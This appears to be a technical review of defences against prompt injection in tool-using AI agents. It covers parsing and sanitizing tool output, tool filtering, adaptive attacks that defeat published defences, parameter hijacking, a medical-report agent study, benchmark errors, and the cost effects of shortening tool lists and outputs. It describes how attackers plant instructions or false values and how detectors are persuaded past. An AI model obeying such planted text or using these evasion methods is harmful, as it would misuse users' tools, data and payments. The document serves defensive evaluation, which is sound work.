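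A hijacked parser has no tools, so if it proposes to forward the user's mail, no program runs the call. CheckTool uses such proposals as a warning. The parser can still write a false or malicious answer, so the protection depends on what its answer may contain. If the answer must be a date, code can reject everything else, but a free-text answer can include the planted instructions, which the main model will then read with tools available. This may be how some attacks got past ParseData.

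A parser that reads several messages at once is easier to abuse. If the assistant puts all six search results in one prompt, instructions in a stranger's message could make the parser report a false date for the printing firm's invoice. Parsing each message in a separate call prevents this. The sub-agents that sort invoices work the same way.

Some parsers need tools. For example, the quarantined model in Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing design can run commands on a copy of the software. Isolation protects the privileged model, which starts from a clean copy and receives only the typed fields. A developer using this design would also have to keep credentials and network access away from the quarantined model, because a hijacked model with both could do damage without passing anything to the privileged model.

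### What parsing misses

Parsing discards text that the task doesn't need, so an attacker does better by planting instructions in text that the task does need. *ARGUS* (2026) calls this context-aware prompt injection. The attacker tailors the text to the current task and puts it in the item that the agent's next decision depends on. For the invoice, this might be a sentence beside the due date about how to handle the payment. A parser that returns only a date would discard it. But if the user wanted a summary of the supplier's payment conditions, the parser would have to keep that part of the message, and a Sanitizer would have to judge whether the sentence was an instruction to the agent or a condition of the contract.

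In parameter hijacking, the attacker plants a false value and needs no instruction. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this gets past both ParseData and CheckTool. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and the agent looks up the doctor's email address but finds a planted statement that gives the attacker's address instead. The address has the right format, and the agent calls only the tool that the user wanted. AgentDojo mostly tests whether an attacker can trigger an unauthorised call, so ParseData's low attack success rates are little evidence of how well it resists parameter hijacking. Yu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark for this kind of attack.

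Typed values are no better against parameter hijacking. Jacob and colleagues don't aim to stop attacks that supply false information, and they note that an attacker could mislead the quarantined model into sending irrelevant values. CaMeL's labels can show that an account number came from a stranger's message, but this helps only if someone has written a policy that uses the labels.

Kearns's medical study shows how much harm can remain once an agent has few permissions. Its application writes reports on hospital patients, including whether a patient has Covid-19. In the original version, one agent had every tool and all the data. Kearns divided the work between several agents, each with a short list of permitted tools and only the data it needed. The new version also built prompts on the server, where users could not alter them, and screened requests for known injection phrases. All patient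 records were synthetic.

Kearns tested each of five small models on 40 attack scenarios, 20 delivered through clinical text fields and 20 through retrieved X-ray records. The table groups the results by the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Attempts on each version | Success: original version | Success: new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything outside the report task, such as disclosing data or misusing tools | 120 | 21.7% | 2.5% |
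| Changing the diagnosis through retrieved records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Changing the diagnosis through clinical text fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The new version stopped nearly all attacks that needed tools or data beyond the report task, and no attack on it disclosed a patient's record. In six trials, a model attempted an unauthorised tool call, but the program blocked it. Attacks that changed the diagnosis through clinical text fields succeeded almost as often as before. They needed no extra tool or data, because the report-writing agent had to read those fields and state a diagnosis. Two scenarios that imitated a doctor's note succeeded against every model in both versions.

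An attacker can cause a false diagnosis through the retrieved records or through the clinical fields. In the new version, the records reach the report-writing agent only through another agent's structured output, while the clinical fields reach it as free text. Kearns suggests that this is why attacks through the records became less successful. That would be evidence that parsing helps in a realistic application, but Kearns did not log how the agents handled the records, and several other controls changed at the same time.

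The study has other limitations. Kearns alone scored the attacks, ran each scenario once per model, and grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results. With only 30 attempts, the success rate for clinical text fields could plausibly be from 56 to 86%. These limitations don't make it likely that the new version substantially reduced those attacks, since measured successes fell only from 23 to 22.

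A false diagnosis is hard to spot because the report looks normal. Kearns proposes checking the model's statements against the diagnostic software's results before anybody uses the report, and flagging any disagreement. An office could check invoices in a similar way. If its contract with the printing firm allows 30 days for payment, code can calculate the expected due date and prompt the user to check any invoice with a different date.

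## Tests with adaptive attackers, and errors in the benchmarks

Most tests of tool restriction and parsing use fixed attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows something about the defence and revises the attack after seeing how the agent responds.

### How little a rate of zero proves

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer, a model that rewrites tool output to remove suspected instructions, stopped every attack in AgentDojo's 949 cases. Suppose each case is an independent trial in which the attack succeeds with probability p. The chance of seeing no successes is then (1 − p)⁹⁴⁹. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

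p = 1 − 0.05^(1/949) ≈ 0.32%.

But the cases aren't independent, because AgentDojo builds them by pairing 97 user tasks with about 35 attacker goals. If every pair with the same user task had the same outcome, there would be only 97 independent trials and the bound would be 3.0%. If the outcome depended only on the attacker's goal, there would be 35 trials and the bound would be 8.2%. Both assumptions are extreme, but they show how much weaker the evidence could be than 949 independent trials would provide.

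The bound also applies only to the attacks in the sample. All 949 cases used the same style of injection, so they show little about how the Sanitizer handles other styles.

Even an attack success rate of 0.32% wouldn't be much protection against an attacker who can keep trying. With 800 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9968⁸⁰⁰, or about 92%.

### Attackers who can try again

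Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to make a model break its own rules. The original publications reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

For the AgentDojo tests, Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search for attacks on 80 cases from three of the four workplaces. One model generated an attack, a second scored how close it came to working, and the first used that feedback to generate another. The search made up to 800 attempts per case, and a case counted as a success if any attempt worked. The table compares this search with one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

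| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack → search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack → search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Marking tool output with special characters | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| PIGuard, a trained detector | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON, which checks whether the agent makes the same calls without the user's request | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

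The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so even a useless defence would have scored perfectly against that attack on that model.

PIGuard resisted the search better than most, but with it, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of user tasks when nobody attacked, compared with 74% without it.

Knowing the defence helped the attacker only slightly. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and in 95% with it.

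Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the best individual in 75%. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. Most submissions still failed. In one challenge, only 0.4% got past MELON on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A defence can stop more than 99% of attempts and still fail against a group of people who keep trying.

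These attackers could watch the agent's tool calls, which a stranger sending an email usually cannot do. However, a stranger may be able to practise on a personal account with the same product. The rates are a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve than of ordinary losses.

### The three-stage test of the Sanitizer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked their own Sanitizer and PromptArmor, another defence that uses a model to find and remove injections, in AgentDojo's Slack suite. They attacked in stages, trying each stage only on the cases where the earlier ones had failed.

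| Stage | What the attacker knew | Attempts | Added successes: PromptArmor | Added successes: Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the defence | A standard AgentDojo attack | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | That many defences look for obvious instructions | Seven fixed templates | 64.0 | 12.5 |
| 3 | How this defence works and how it responded | 10 rounds of revision | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | | | 75.5% | 30.0% |

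The caption labels the stage figures as numbers of attacks but the total as a rate. The inconsistency makes little difference because the suite has 105 cases, so a count is close to its percentage. If the totals are counts, the rates are 71.9% and 28.6%.

PromptArmor's published attack success rate for the whole of AgentDojo was 0.47%, so it is another defense whose near-zero rate rose sharply under different attacks. The Sanitizer did much better, but its 30% attack success rate is hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim of "perfect security" on four public benchmarks. Even on the fixed attacks, the Sanitizer's rates were 16.33% on Agent Security Bench and 0.3% on InjecAgent.

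The second stage, whose templates were fixed, accounted for 12.5 of the 30 points, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that the Sanitizer had a non-trivial failure rate only in the third stage. Testing with AgentDojo's standard attack therefore underestimated the risk from other fixed attacks as well as from adaptive ones.

In the third stage, the attacker succeeded within ten rounds in one in five of the remaining cases (17.5 of 87.5 percentage points). Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving only after 100 to 200 attempts, so an attacker with more rounds would probably have raised the total success rate against the Sanitizer above 30%.

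Bhagwatkar and colleagues publish two examples of attacks that got through. In both, the Sanitizer flagged the tool's output as unsafe, then passed on a rewritten version that still contained the attack. A developer could have blocked both attacks by discarding any flagged output. But the Sanitizer also flagged a genuine bank account number in a task with no attack, so this stricter rule would prevent some legitimate work.

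### Adaptive tests of controls outside the model

Nasr and colleagues did not test the tool filter or CaMeL, which both decide what the agent may do before it reads any tool output. They reasoned that the attack was "guaranteed to fail" in most of their chosen cases, because planted text could not affect the plan. This argument is fairly strong, but it is based on the design of the defences and not on a test. Nasr and colleagues add that such defences suit fewer tasks, and they suggest testing them on tasks where the plan must depend on what the agent reads.

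Other researchers have tested Progent, which checks each tool call and its arguments against rules. A helper model writes these rules and updates them during the task, so an adaptive attacker can target that model as well as the agent. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defences that covers both Progent and CaMeL, warns that tuning an attack against one helper model and testing it against another gives only a lower bound on the attack success rate, because an attacker who tuned it against the actual helper model might do better.

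*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduced and extended Progent's own adaptive test on an open-weight model. The attack success rate was 4.2% before the attacker adapted and 2.6% afterwards. An attacker who adapts should do at least as well as before, because they can always reuse the fixed attack. The drop is therefore probably due to random variation or a weak search, and the result is only weak evidence of resistance. The paper describes its results as preliminary and reports a sample size of three.

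*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a narrower problem, whether an attacker could make a model reveal secrets in its prompt. An automated attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a check in the application's code inspected each answer before the user received it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for controls in code, but a known secret is easy to detect. Determining in code whether a paragraph about a customer should leave the company would be much harder.

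*PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker model by rewarding it for successful attacks. No defence it tested both resisted these attacks and kept utility high. PIGuard's results show the same trade-off.

### Errors in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found two errors in AgentDojo that made agents look less useful under attack than they were. In some cases, the planted text replaced information that the task needed. For example, one user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack overwrites the amount and the payment details, so the agent can't pay it even if it ignores the attacker.

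AgentDojo also marked some tasks as failed when the agent had completed them. In one, the agent had to send Alice a summary of an article, and the check required exactly one new message in her inbox. If an attacker also got the agent to message Alice, she received two messages, so the check failed even though the agent had sent the summary.

After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed these errors, GPT-4o's utility under attack with no defence rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. It rose most in the Slack suite, by almost 20 points. The attack success rate barely changed, from 34.22% to 34.32%, so the errors had distorted measured utility much more than measured security.

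Part of the Sanitizer's apparent benefit came from errors in the benchmark. In the original version of the benchmark, the Sanitizer raised utility under attack by 7.1 points, from 60.87% to 67.99%. In the corrected version, the gain was 0.4 points, from 72.19% to 72.59%. These averages give each workplace equal weight. Weighting them by the number of cases instead gives a gain of about 13 points before the correction and 5 afterwards.

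Agent Security Bench had a more serious problem. The agent chose a few tools for each step of a task, and the benchmark then added the attacker's tool even if the agent had not chosen it. An attack counted as successful if the agent used that tool. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped the benchmark from adding tools the agent had not chosen, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o fell to 9.25%.

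The paper gives the original attack success rate without a defence as 73.58%, but an appendix lists that figure for a defence that marks tool output with special characters, and gives 67.50% for no defence. This discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion for GPT-4o, but that conclusion doesn't fully extend to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's rate fell only from 62.58% to 52.92%, so most of the successful attacks on that model did not depend on the forced tool.

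Agent Security Bench measured utility only by whether the agent called the expected tools, in any order. The tools returned the same reply whatever the agent asked. Llama tended to call every available tool, so it got a perfect utility score when there was no attack.

The drop in attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% with Progent on this benchmark probably reflects the forced tool too, given the high starting rate. The test still has some value, since a company might install a malicious tool by mistake, but handling such a tool is a different problem from resisting instructions planted in an email.

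### Why published scores do not line up

Published attack success rates for undefended GPT-4o on AgentDojo range from 24.3% to about 58%.

| Source | Rate | How the test differed |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | 48% and 58% | Two sets of results, from the version with 629 cases |
| Shi and colleagues | 39.9% | Their own runs for Progent |
| Betser and colleagues | 24.3% | Average weighted by the number of cases in each workplace |
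| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, main results | 57.69% | One standard attack |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, appendix | 34.22% | A different standard attack, with equal weight for each workplace |

The averaging method alone can change a result considerably. The 34.22% in the last row would be about 23% if it were weighted by cases, because the workspace suite has more than half of the 949 cases and few attacks succeeded there. The version with 629 cases gives that suite less weight. Two research groups could therefore test the same agent, get the same results in every suite and publish different totals.

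Some comparisons also mix new results with old ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce MELON, PromptArmor and CaMeL, so they copied the published figures and marked them as copied. Their baseline without a defence may also be partly copied. It has a 57.69% attack success rate and 50.01% utility under attack, with the same margins of error as the appendix's 34.22% and 60.87%. The baseline's averages match older AgentDojo results, which suggests that somebody replaced the averages but left the margins unchanged. If so, the Sanitizer's reported gain of 19 points in utility under attack is misleading, and the appendix's gain of 7.1 points is fairer.

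The Sanitizer's effect on ordinary tasks is also uncertain. It lowers benign utility by nine points in the main results but by 15 points in the appendix.

Results from one model may not apply to another. *AgentSentry* (2026) found that the tool filter reduced the average attack success rate to 5.58% on GPT-4o. On Qwen3-Max, no attack succeeded, but mostly because the agent did almost nothing. It completed only 6 of the 97 user tasks (6.19%) when nobody attacked.

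In ParseData, a model extracts only the data an agent needs. Yu and colleagues say that combining it with a check for triggered tool calls gives the lowest attack success rate to date. They compared it with four other defences on three open models, but used three fixed attacks, and an attacker could adapt to ParseData too. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 0.00% for the Sanitizer with GPT-4o. These results can't show which defence is better, because the researchers used different models and Yu and colleagues did not test the Sanitizer.

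### What an attacker cannot talk past

An attacker can change a model's decision by improving the wording of an attack, but no wording can make a mail service accept a credential that lacks permission to send. The most useful thing to check about a defence is therefore whether a model that reads the attacker's text makes the final decision.

| Protection | What makes the final decision | What an attacker can still do |
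|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool and refusing calls to it | Ordinary code | Misuse the remaining tools |
| A credential without the permission | The service that receives the call | Use another credential that the agent can find |
| A field of a fixed type | Ordinary code | Supply a false value |
| Rules set before the agent reads outside text | Ordinary code | Anything the rules allow |
| A judge, detector or sanitizer | A model that reads text the attacker can influence | Persuade the model |

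The tool filter also uses a model, but an attacker's email cannot influence its choice of tools.

Filtering tools doesn't reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it limits what an attacker can achieve by rewording an injection. Suppose a filter keeps exactly the tools each task needs. In 17% of AgentDojo's original cases, those tools are also enough for the attack. An adaptive attacker who succeeded in all of these cases would have a success rate of 17%, however many attempts they made. That is more than twice the 7.5% that Debenedetti and colleagues measured with a fixed attack, but far below the rates that Nasr and colleagues achieved against defences that rely on a model's judgement. If the filter keeps unnecessary tools, the limit is higher.

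An adaptive attacker facing such a filter would concentrate on that 17%, for example by supplying a false account number when the user wants to pay a bill. Older benchmarks contain few attacks of this kind. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it, with 90 harmless and 1,433 attacked runs for each combination of model and defence. Its version of CaMeL accepts a recipient or an amount only from a trusted field, and the researchers decided which fields to trust. An attacker can't get around that rule with persuasive text, but a single field wrongly marked as trusted could let a false account number through.

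## Studies of cost and accuracy: fewer tools and shorter outputs

Companies also have reasons besides security to limit tools and shorten outputs. A model rereads its whole context on every turn, so an unneeded tool description or an old search result adds to the cost each time and may lead the model to a worse choice. Research on this mostly measures tokens and completed tasks, and the method that saves the most tokens doesn't always make an agent safer.

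### What tool descriptions cost

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a set-up with five MCP servers and 58 tools. The tool descriptions took about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything, or about 950 per tool. At that length, the office assistant's twelve tools would add about 11,000 tokens to every turn. With descriptions of roughly 200 tokens, the figure given in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), the total would fall to about 2,400.

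Anthropic's remedy is tool search. The model starts with a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens to describe, and perhaps a few tools it uses often. When it needs something else, it searches the names and descriptions of the remaining tools, and the program adds the few matching tools to the context. In Anthropic's example, this cut the context at the start of a task from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls that an 85% reduction, although its figures give 89%. On an internal test with large tool libraries, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%.

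GitHub made a similar change to its coding assistant, Copilot, cutting the built-in tools shown by default from 40 to 13 (*How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*, 2025). It put the others into four groups, which the model can open when needed. On coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tasks completed rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. In a test on live traffic, responses finished an average of 400 milliseconds sooner. GitHub says that with all 40 tools the agent ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and called ones it didn't need.

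Both companies report on products they sell, and neither gives the number of tasks in its tests. GitHub also introduced a new way of choosing which groups to open. In one passage it credits the gain of 2 to 5 points to all the changes, and in another to the shorter list alone, so the list's own effect is uncertain.

### Longer lists and wrong choices

*RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) tested much longer lists. A Qwen model was given web-search tasks and between 1 and 11,100 candidate MCP servers, only one of which suited the task. The model succeeded more than 90% of the time when the right server was among the first 30 or so, and mostly failed when it was beyond about the hundredth.

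They then compared three ways of presenting the servers. When the model received every description, it chose the right server 13.62% of the time. Filtering by keyword raised this to 18.20%. Searching by meaning and passing on only the best match raised it to 43.13% and cut the average prompt from 2,134 tokens to 1,084.

This result is weak evidence for short tool lists, though it is often cited as the main case for them. Gan and Sun describe 20 trials per method, which would give accuracies in steps of 5%, but none of the three accuracies is a multiple of 5%. A prompt of 2,134 tokens also has room for only about ten descriptions of 200 tokens, so this comparison can't have involved thousands of servers. A system that still picks the wrong server more than half the time would also be of little use in an office.

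Babu and Iyer (2026) ran a better-documented experiment in *ToolChoiceConfusion*. Four models attempted 102 tasks involving email, calendars and files, with 100 simulated tools. Babu and Iyer wrote a contract for each tool, and a program used the contracts to find the shortest sequence of tool calls that would reach the user's goal, much as in the causal gating described earlier. For example, the agent has to find a dentist's appointment before it can move it, so the program shows only the search tool at first.

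| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 5,039 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 4,407 |
| Every tool whose inputs are available | 5.7 | 65% | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest route | 1.9 | 99% | 2,555 |
| The next tool on the shortest route | 1 | 99% | 2,405 |

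The 99% in the last row is largely a result of the design, because the program shows the model one tool, nearly always the correct one, and instructs it to call a tool. Babu and Iyer also wrote both the tasks and the contracts, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when a contract is wrong or a goal is hard to define. The keyword rows are more informative. With five tools on the list, the agents used less than a fifth of the tokens they used with all 100, but their completion rate was 22 points lower.

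Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 tools, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% with all the tools and 94% when given only the next tool it needed. Opus 4.5 also gained much less from tool search than Opus 4 did. Limiting the tools may therefore improve accuracy less as models get better. It still saves tokens when accuracy has no room to improve. Sonnet 4 used 24,858 tokens per task with every tool and 1,819 with one.

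The number of tools may also matter less than how similar they are. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), which studies skills rather than tools, identifies similarity between options as the main cause of selection errors. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that going from 100 to 500 scientific tools brought no consistent gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. The paper attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two calculators with slightly different assumptions, which push the right tool out of the search results or make it harder for the model to pick when they appear beside it. A developer who wants better accuracy could start by merging or removing tools that do almost the same thing.

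### When the right tool is missing

A short list saves nothing if the agent can't do the task with it. Repantis and colleagues, who work at Meta, therefore measure how much better a list is than a random one of the same length. If one of N tools is right and the program shows K of them at random, the chance of including the right one is K/N. If the actual list includes it with probability P, the score in bits is

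log₂(P ÷ (K/N)),

and each extra bit means the list is twice as good relative to chance.

In a test with 370 tools, a list of 50 included the right tool for 90.8% of requests. A small learned program that chose the list length for each request reached 90.3% with an average of 7.4 tools. If every list had the average length for its method, the scores would be about 2.7 bits for the 50-tool lists and 5.5 bits for the shorter ones.

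On a benchmark with 3,251 tools and 50 candidates per request, the adaptive lists did slightly worse overall than a fixed list of five. They included the right tool for 61.9% of requests, compared with 64.7% for the fixed list. But a fixed list of five always misses the right tool when the search ranks it sixth or lower, while the adaptive lists included 16.7% of the right tools ranked between 6th and 20th.

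The length of the list also affected how often the model chose the right tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 93.1% of the time with adaptive lists and 87.1% with lists fixed at five tools. That model is newer than the ones in the other experiments, so extra tools seem to cause some mistakes even in fairly capable models.

Small failure rates add up over a long task. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) showed the model three of 121 tools for each request, and the right one was among them 97.1% of the time. If a task needed five such searches and the results were independent, the chance of finding the right tool all five times would be 0.971⁵, or about 86%. The agent could search again after a failure, but only if it noticed that a tool was missing.

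Searches of this kind rank tools by how well they match the request and ignore privilege, so a search could return a tool that exports a whole mailbox and omit one that reads a single message. The experiments with ToolPrivBench suggest that many models would use the broad tool if the narrow one seemed unavailable.

### Saving tokens leaves the permissions in place

Tool search and GitHub's groups shorten the list of tools at the start of a task, but by design the model can still get any tool later. Anthropic advertises access to the full library. If the office assistant used tool search, a planted instruction to forward mail could lead the model to search for a tool that sends mail, and the program would add that tool to the context.

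A developer can get both benefits by first removing the tools and permissions the agent's job doesn't need, then using search on what remains. The earlier audit would leave the invoice assistant with five tools, too few for search to be worthwhile. Anthropic says tool search helps less with fewer than ten tools, since each search adds a step.

### Ways to shorten an output

Outputs often take up more room than descriptions. Suppose the assistant's mail search returns 5,000 tokens. A developer could shorten this in six ways.

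The simplest way to shorten a tool's output is to select fields at the tool. The program either requests only certain fields from the mail service or uses fixed code to extract them from the full record.

Paging returns the results in parts, such as the first ten messages and a marker that the model can use to request the next ten. Truncation cuts the text at a fixed length. The tool should mark any omission, or the model may act as if an invoice on a later page doesn't exist.

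The program can also drop old tool outputs. The model reads each output in full when it arrives, but after a certain number of turns the program replaces the output with a short note that the text was omitted. The model's reasoning and tool calls stay in the context.

Summarizing keeps more of the content. A model reads a long output, or the whole history of the task, and replaces it with a shorter version.

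Finally, the agent can write a short program that calls the tool, filters or adds up the output, and returns only the result to the model.

### What three fields save

Suppose the program reduces the 5,000-token search result to three fields totalling 50 tokens: the supplier's name from the company's own list, the due date and the message's identifier. If the task has ten more steps and the model processes the result again at each one, it processes 500 tokens instead of 50,000, a saving of 99%.

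The saving in money is smaller because of caching. Providers store the work the model has done on earlier text and charge less when the next turn begins with the same text. According to Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, cached text can be up to ten times cheaper. If the model reads L tokens at n steps, pays full price the first time and a fraction c of it afterwards, the cost is

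L × (1 + c(n − 1)).

With c = 0.1 and n = 10, the raw result costs as much as 9,500 tokens at full price.

| What enters the context | Tokens read | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The raw result | 50,000 | 9,500 |
| Three fields, selected by code | 500 | 95 |
| Three fields, extracted by a second model at the same price | 5,500 | 5,095 |

With caching, selecting fields saves the equivalent of about 9,400 tokens instead of 49,500. If a second model extracts the fields, it has to read the full result once, which reduces the saving to about 4,400. This figure doesn't account for the extraction prompt or the tokens the second model writes.

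Keeping the message's identifier lets the assistant fetch the message again with one extra call if it later needs the bank details. If the program discarded the identifier too, the assistant would have to repeat the search.

### Dropping old outputs or summarizing them

Lindenbauer and colleagues, most of whom work at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, compared two of these methods on coding tasks. In their preliminary test, tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so coding agents are a natural place to look for savings. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems.

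One version kept the ten latest outputs and replaced older ones with a note. Another kept the last ten turns in full and summarized older turns in batches of 21. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Solved: full history | Old outputs dropped | Summaries | Cost: full history | Old outputs dropped | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
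| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Dropping old outputs roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups, and summaries did no better overall despite being more complicated. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces performance, but they mark one exception in their results as statistically significant. With reasoning switched on, Gemini solved 202 of 500 problems with its full history, 182 when the program dropped old outputs and 157 with summaries. A company would have to decide whether saving 32 cents per problem was worth leaving 20 or 45 more problems unsolved.

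Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the bill, partly because each one covers new text that can't be read from the cache. Summaries also tended to make agents work for longer. Gemini without reasoning took an average of 52 turns with summaries and 44 when the program dropped old outputs. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop.

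The right number of outputs to keep depends on the agent. On OpenHands, another coding agent, keeping only ten sharply reduced performance, and dropping old outputs worked as well as summarizing them only after Lindenbauer and colleagues raised the number to 58. They also tried a combination that drops old outputs first and summarizes only when a task becomes very long. It cost 7% less than dropping outputs alone and 11% less than summarizing alone, but they tested it on just 50 problems.

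### Better instructions for the summarizer

In *ACON*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the information lost in summaries. They ran an agent on practice tasks with and without compression and collected the tasks it completed only without compression. A model compared the two records of each task, identified what compression had removed, and rewrote the compressor's instructions. In a second round, the model looked at successful tasks to find information the agent never used and made the instructions stricter about length.

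The experiments used GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps. The researchers compressed either the history, once it passed a certain length, or each long tool output as it arrived. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks. It compares the instructions after both rounds of refinement with a general request to summarize.

| Difficulty | Tasks | No compression | History: general request | History: ACON | Outputs: general request | Outputs: ACON |
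|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 57 | 46 | 38 | 49 | 37 | 47 |
| Medium | 48 | 23 | 20 | 27 | 17 | 23 |
| Hard | 63 | 25 | 15 | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 94 | 73 | 95 | 71 | 90 |

With a general request to summarize, the agent lost more than 20 of the 94 tasks, which is a good reason to test such a request before adding it. With the refined instructions, it lost almost none overall, but the number of hard tasks it completed fell from 25 to 19 with a compressed history and to 20 with compressed outputs. Some of that drop may be chance, but it is also what one would expect if long tasks depend on details that look unimportant at the time of compression. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no guarantee" that the necessary details survive.

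Compression shrank the largest context during a task by about a quarter on AppWorld and by as much as 54% on a question-answering benchmark. It saved proportionally less money. With a small model as the compressor, the cost per AppWorld task fell from $0.331 to $0.285 when compressing the history and $0.272 when compressing outputs, before any discount for caching. Tasks also took longer because the agent had to wait for the compressor. In a separate timing test that also used a small model as the agent, the median time rose from 73 seconds to 88 when compressing the history and 102 when compressing outputs.

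Smaller agents gained more from compression, probably because long contexts distract small models more. Qwen3-14B completed 25.6% of AppWorld tasks without compression and 33.9% with it.

### Processing data in code

Coding agents already write programs, and Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) proposes that agents call ordinary tools by writing programs too. Suppose an agent has to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from a file store into a sales database. With direct tool calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it all out again in the next call, which could add 50,000 tokens and might introduce copying errors. If the agent writes a program instead, the transcript goes straight from one tool to the other.

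The post's reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, or 98.7%, illustrates what loading fewer tool descriptions and filtering data could save, but Anthropic doesn't describe an experiment behind it. The company reports a smaller, measured saving in its post on advanced tool use, where calling tools from code cut average use on complex research tasks from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37%. Accuracy rose on two tests, from 25.6% to 28.5% and from 46.5% to 51.2%.

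Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) applies the method to web pages, which are long and full of irrelevant text. On two search benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, filtering in code improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens. All of these are the vendor's own figures, but the two measured savings, 24% and 37%, are a more realistic guide than 98.7%.

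Code works best when the task needs a total, a count or a few matching rows. In one of Anthropic's examples, a manager asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. A program reads more than 2,000 expenses and returns two or three names. The program would help much less if the manager asked whether the expenses looked reasonable, because the model would have to read them itself.

### Does a shorter context protect the agent?

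Kang et al. and Lindenbauer et al. measured completed tasks, tokens and cost. Their experiments did not include planted instructions, so good compression results are not evidence of security. The tests of ParseData and the Sanitizer are more relevant, but those methods are designed to stop attacks, so their results may not apply to a summarizer built to save tokens. Readers therefore have to estimate how much protection each compression method offers from how it works.

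Selecting fields with fixed code gives the most protection, because the model never reads planted text outside those fields. A developer who does this only to save tokens gets the same protection, provided the fields don't hold free text. But that developer might well keep each message's subject line, which is short and useful but can contain instructions written by a stranger.

Truncation and paging keep an attacker's instructions from the model only by luck, since the attacker can put them at the beginning of the output. Dropping old outputs can't prevent an immediate attack because the model reads each output in full first. In the SWE-agent set-up, the text then stays in the context for about ten turns. Dropping it afterwards could help against the delayed attack that Debenedetti and colleagues describe, in which planted instructions take effect when a later task makes the right tool available.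 But if the model has repeated the instructions in its own reasoning, the program keeps that copy.

Summaries can make an agent less safe. If the summarizer includes a planted instruction in the summary, the main model receives it without the label that marked it as tool output. ACON's compressor is meant to keep anything the agent may need, such as a requirement to log in before taking an action, and an attacker can word an instruction to look like such a requirement. A summary can also omit a warning the user gave at the start, such as not to send anything to an outside address. The agent may then send something it would otherwise have held back.

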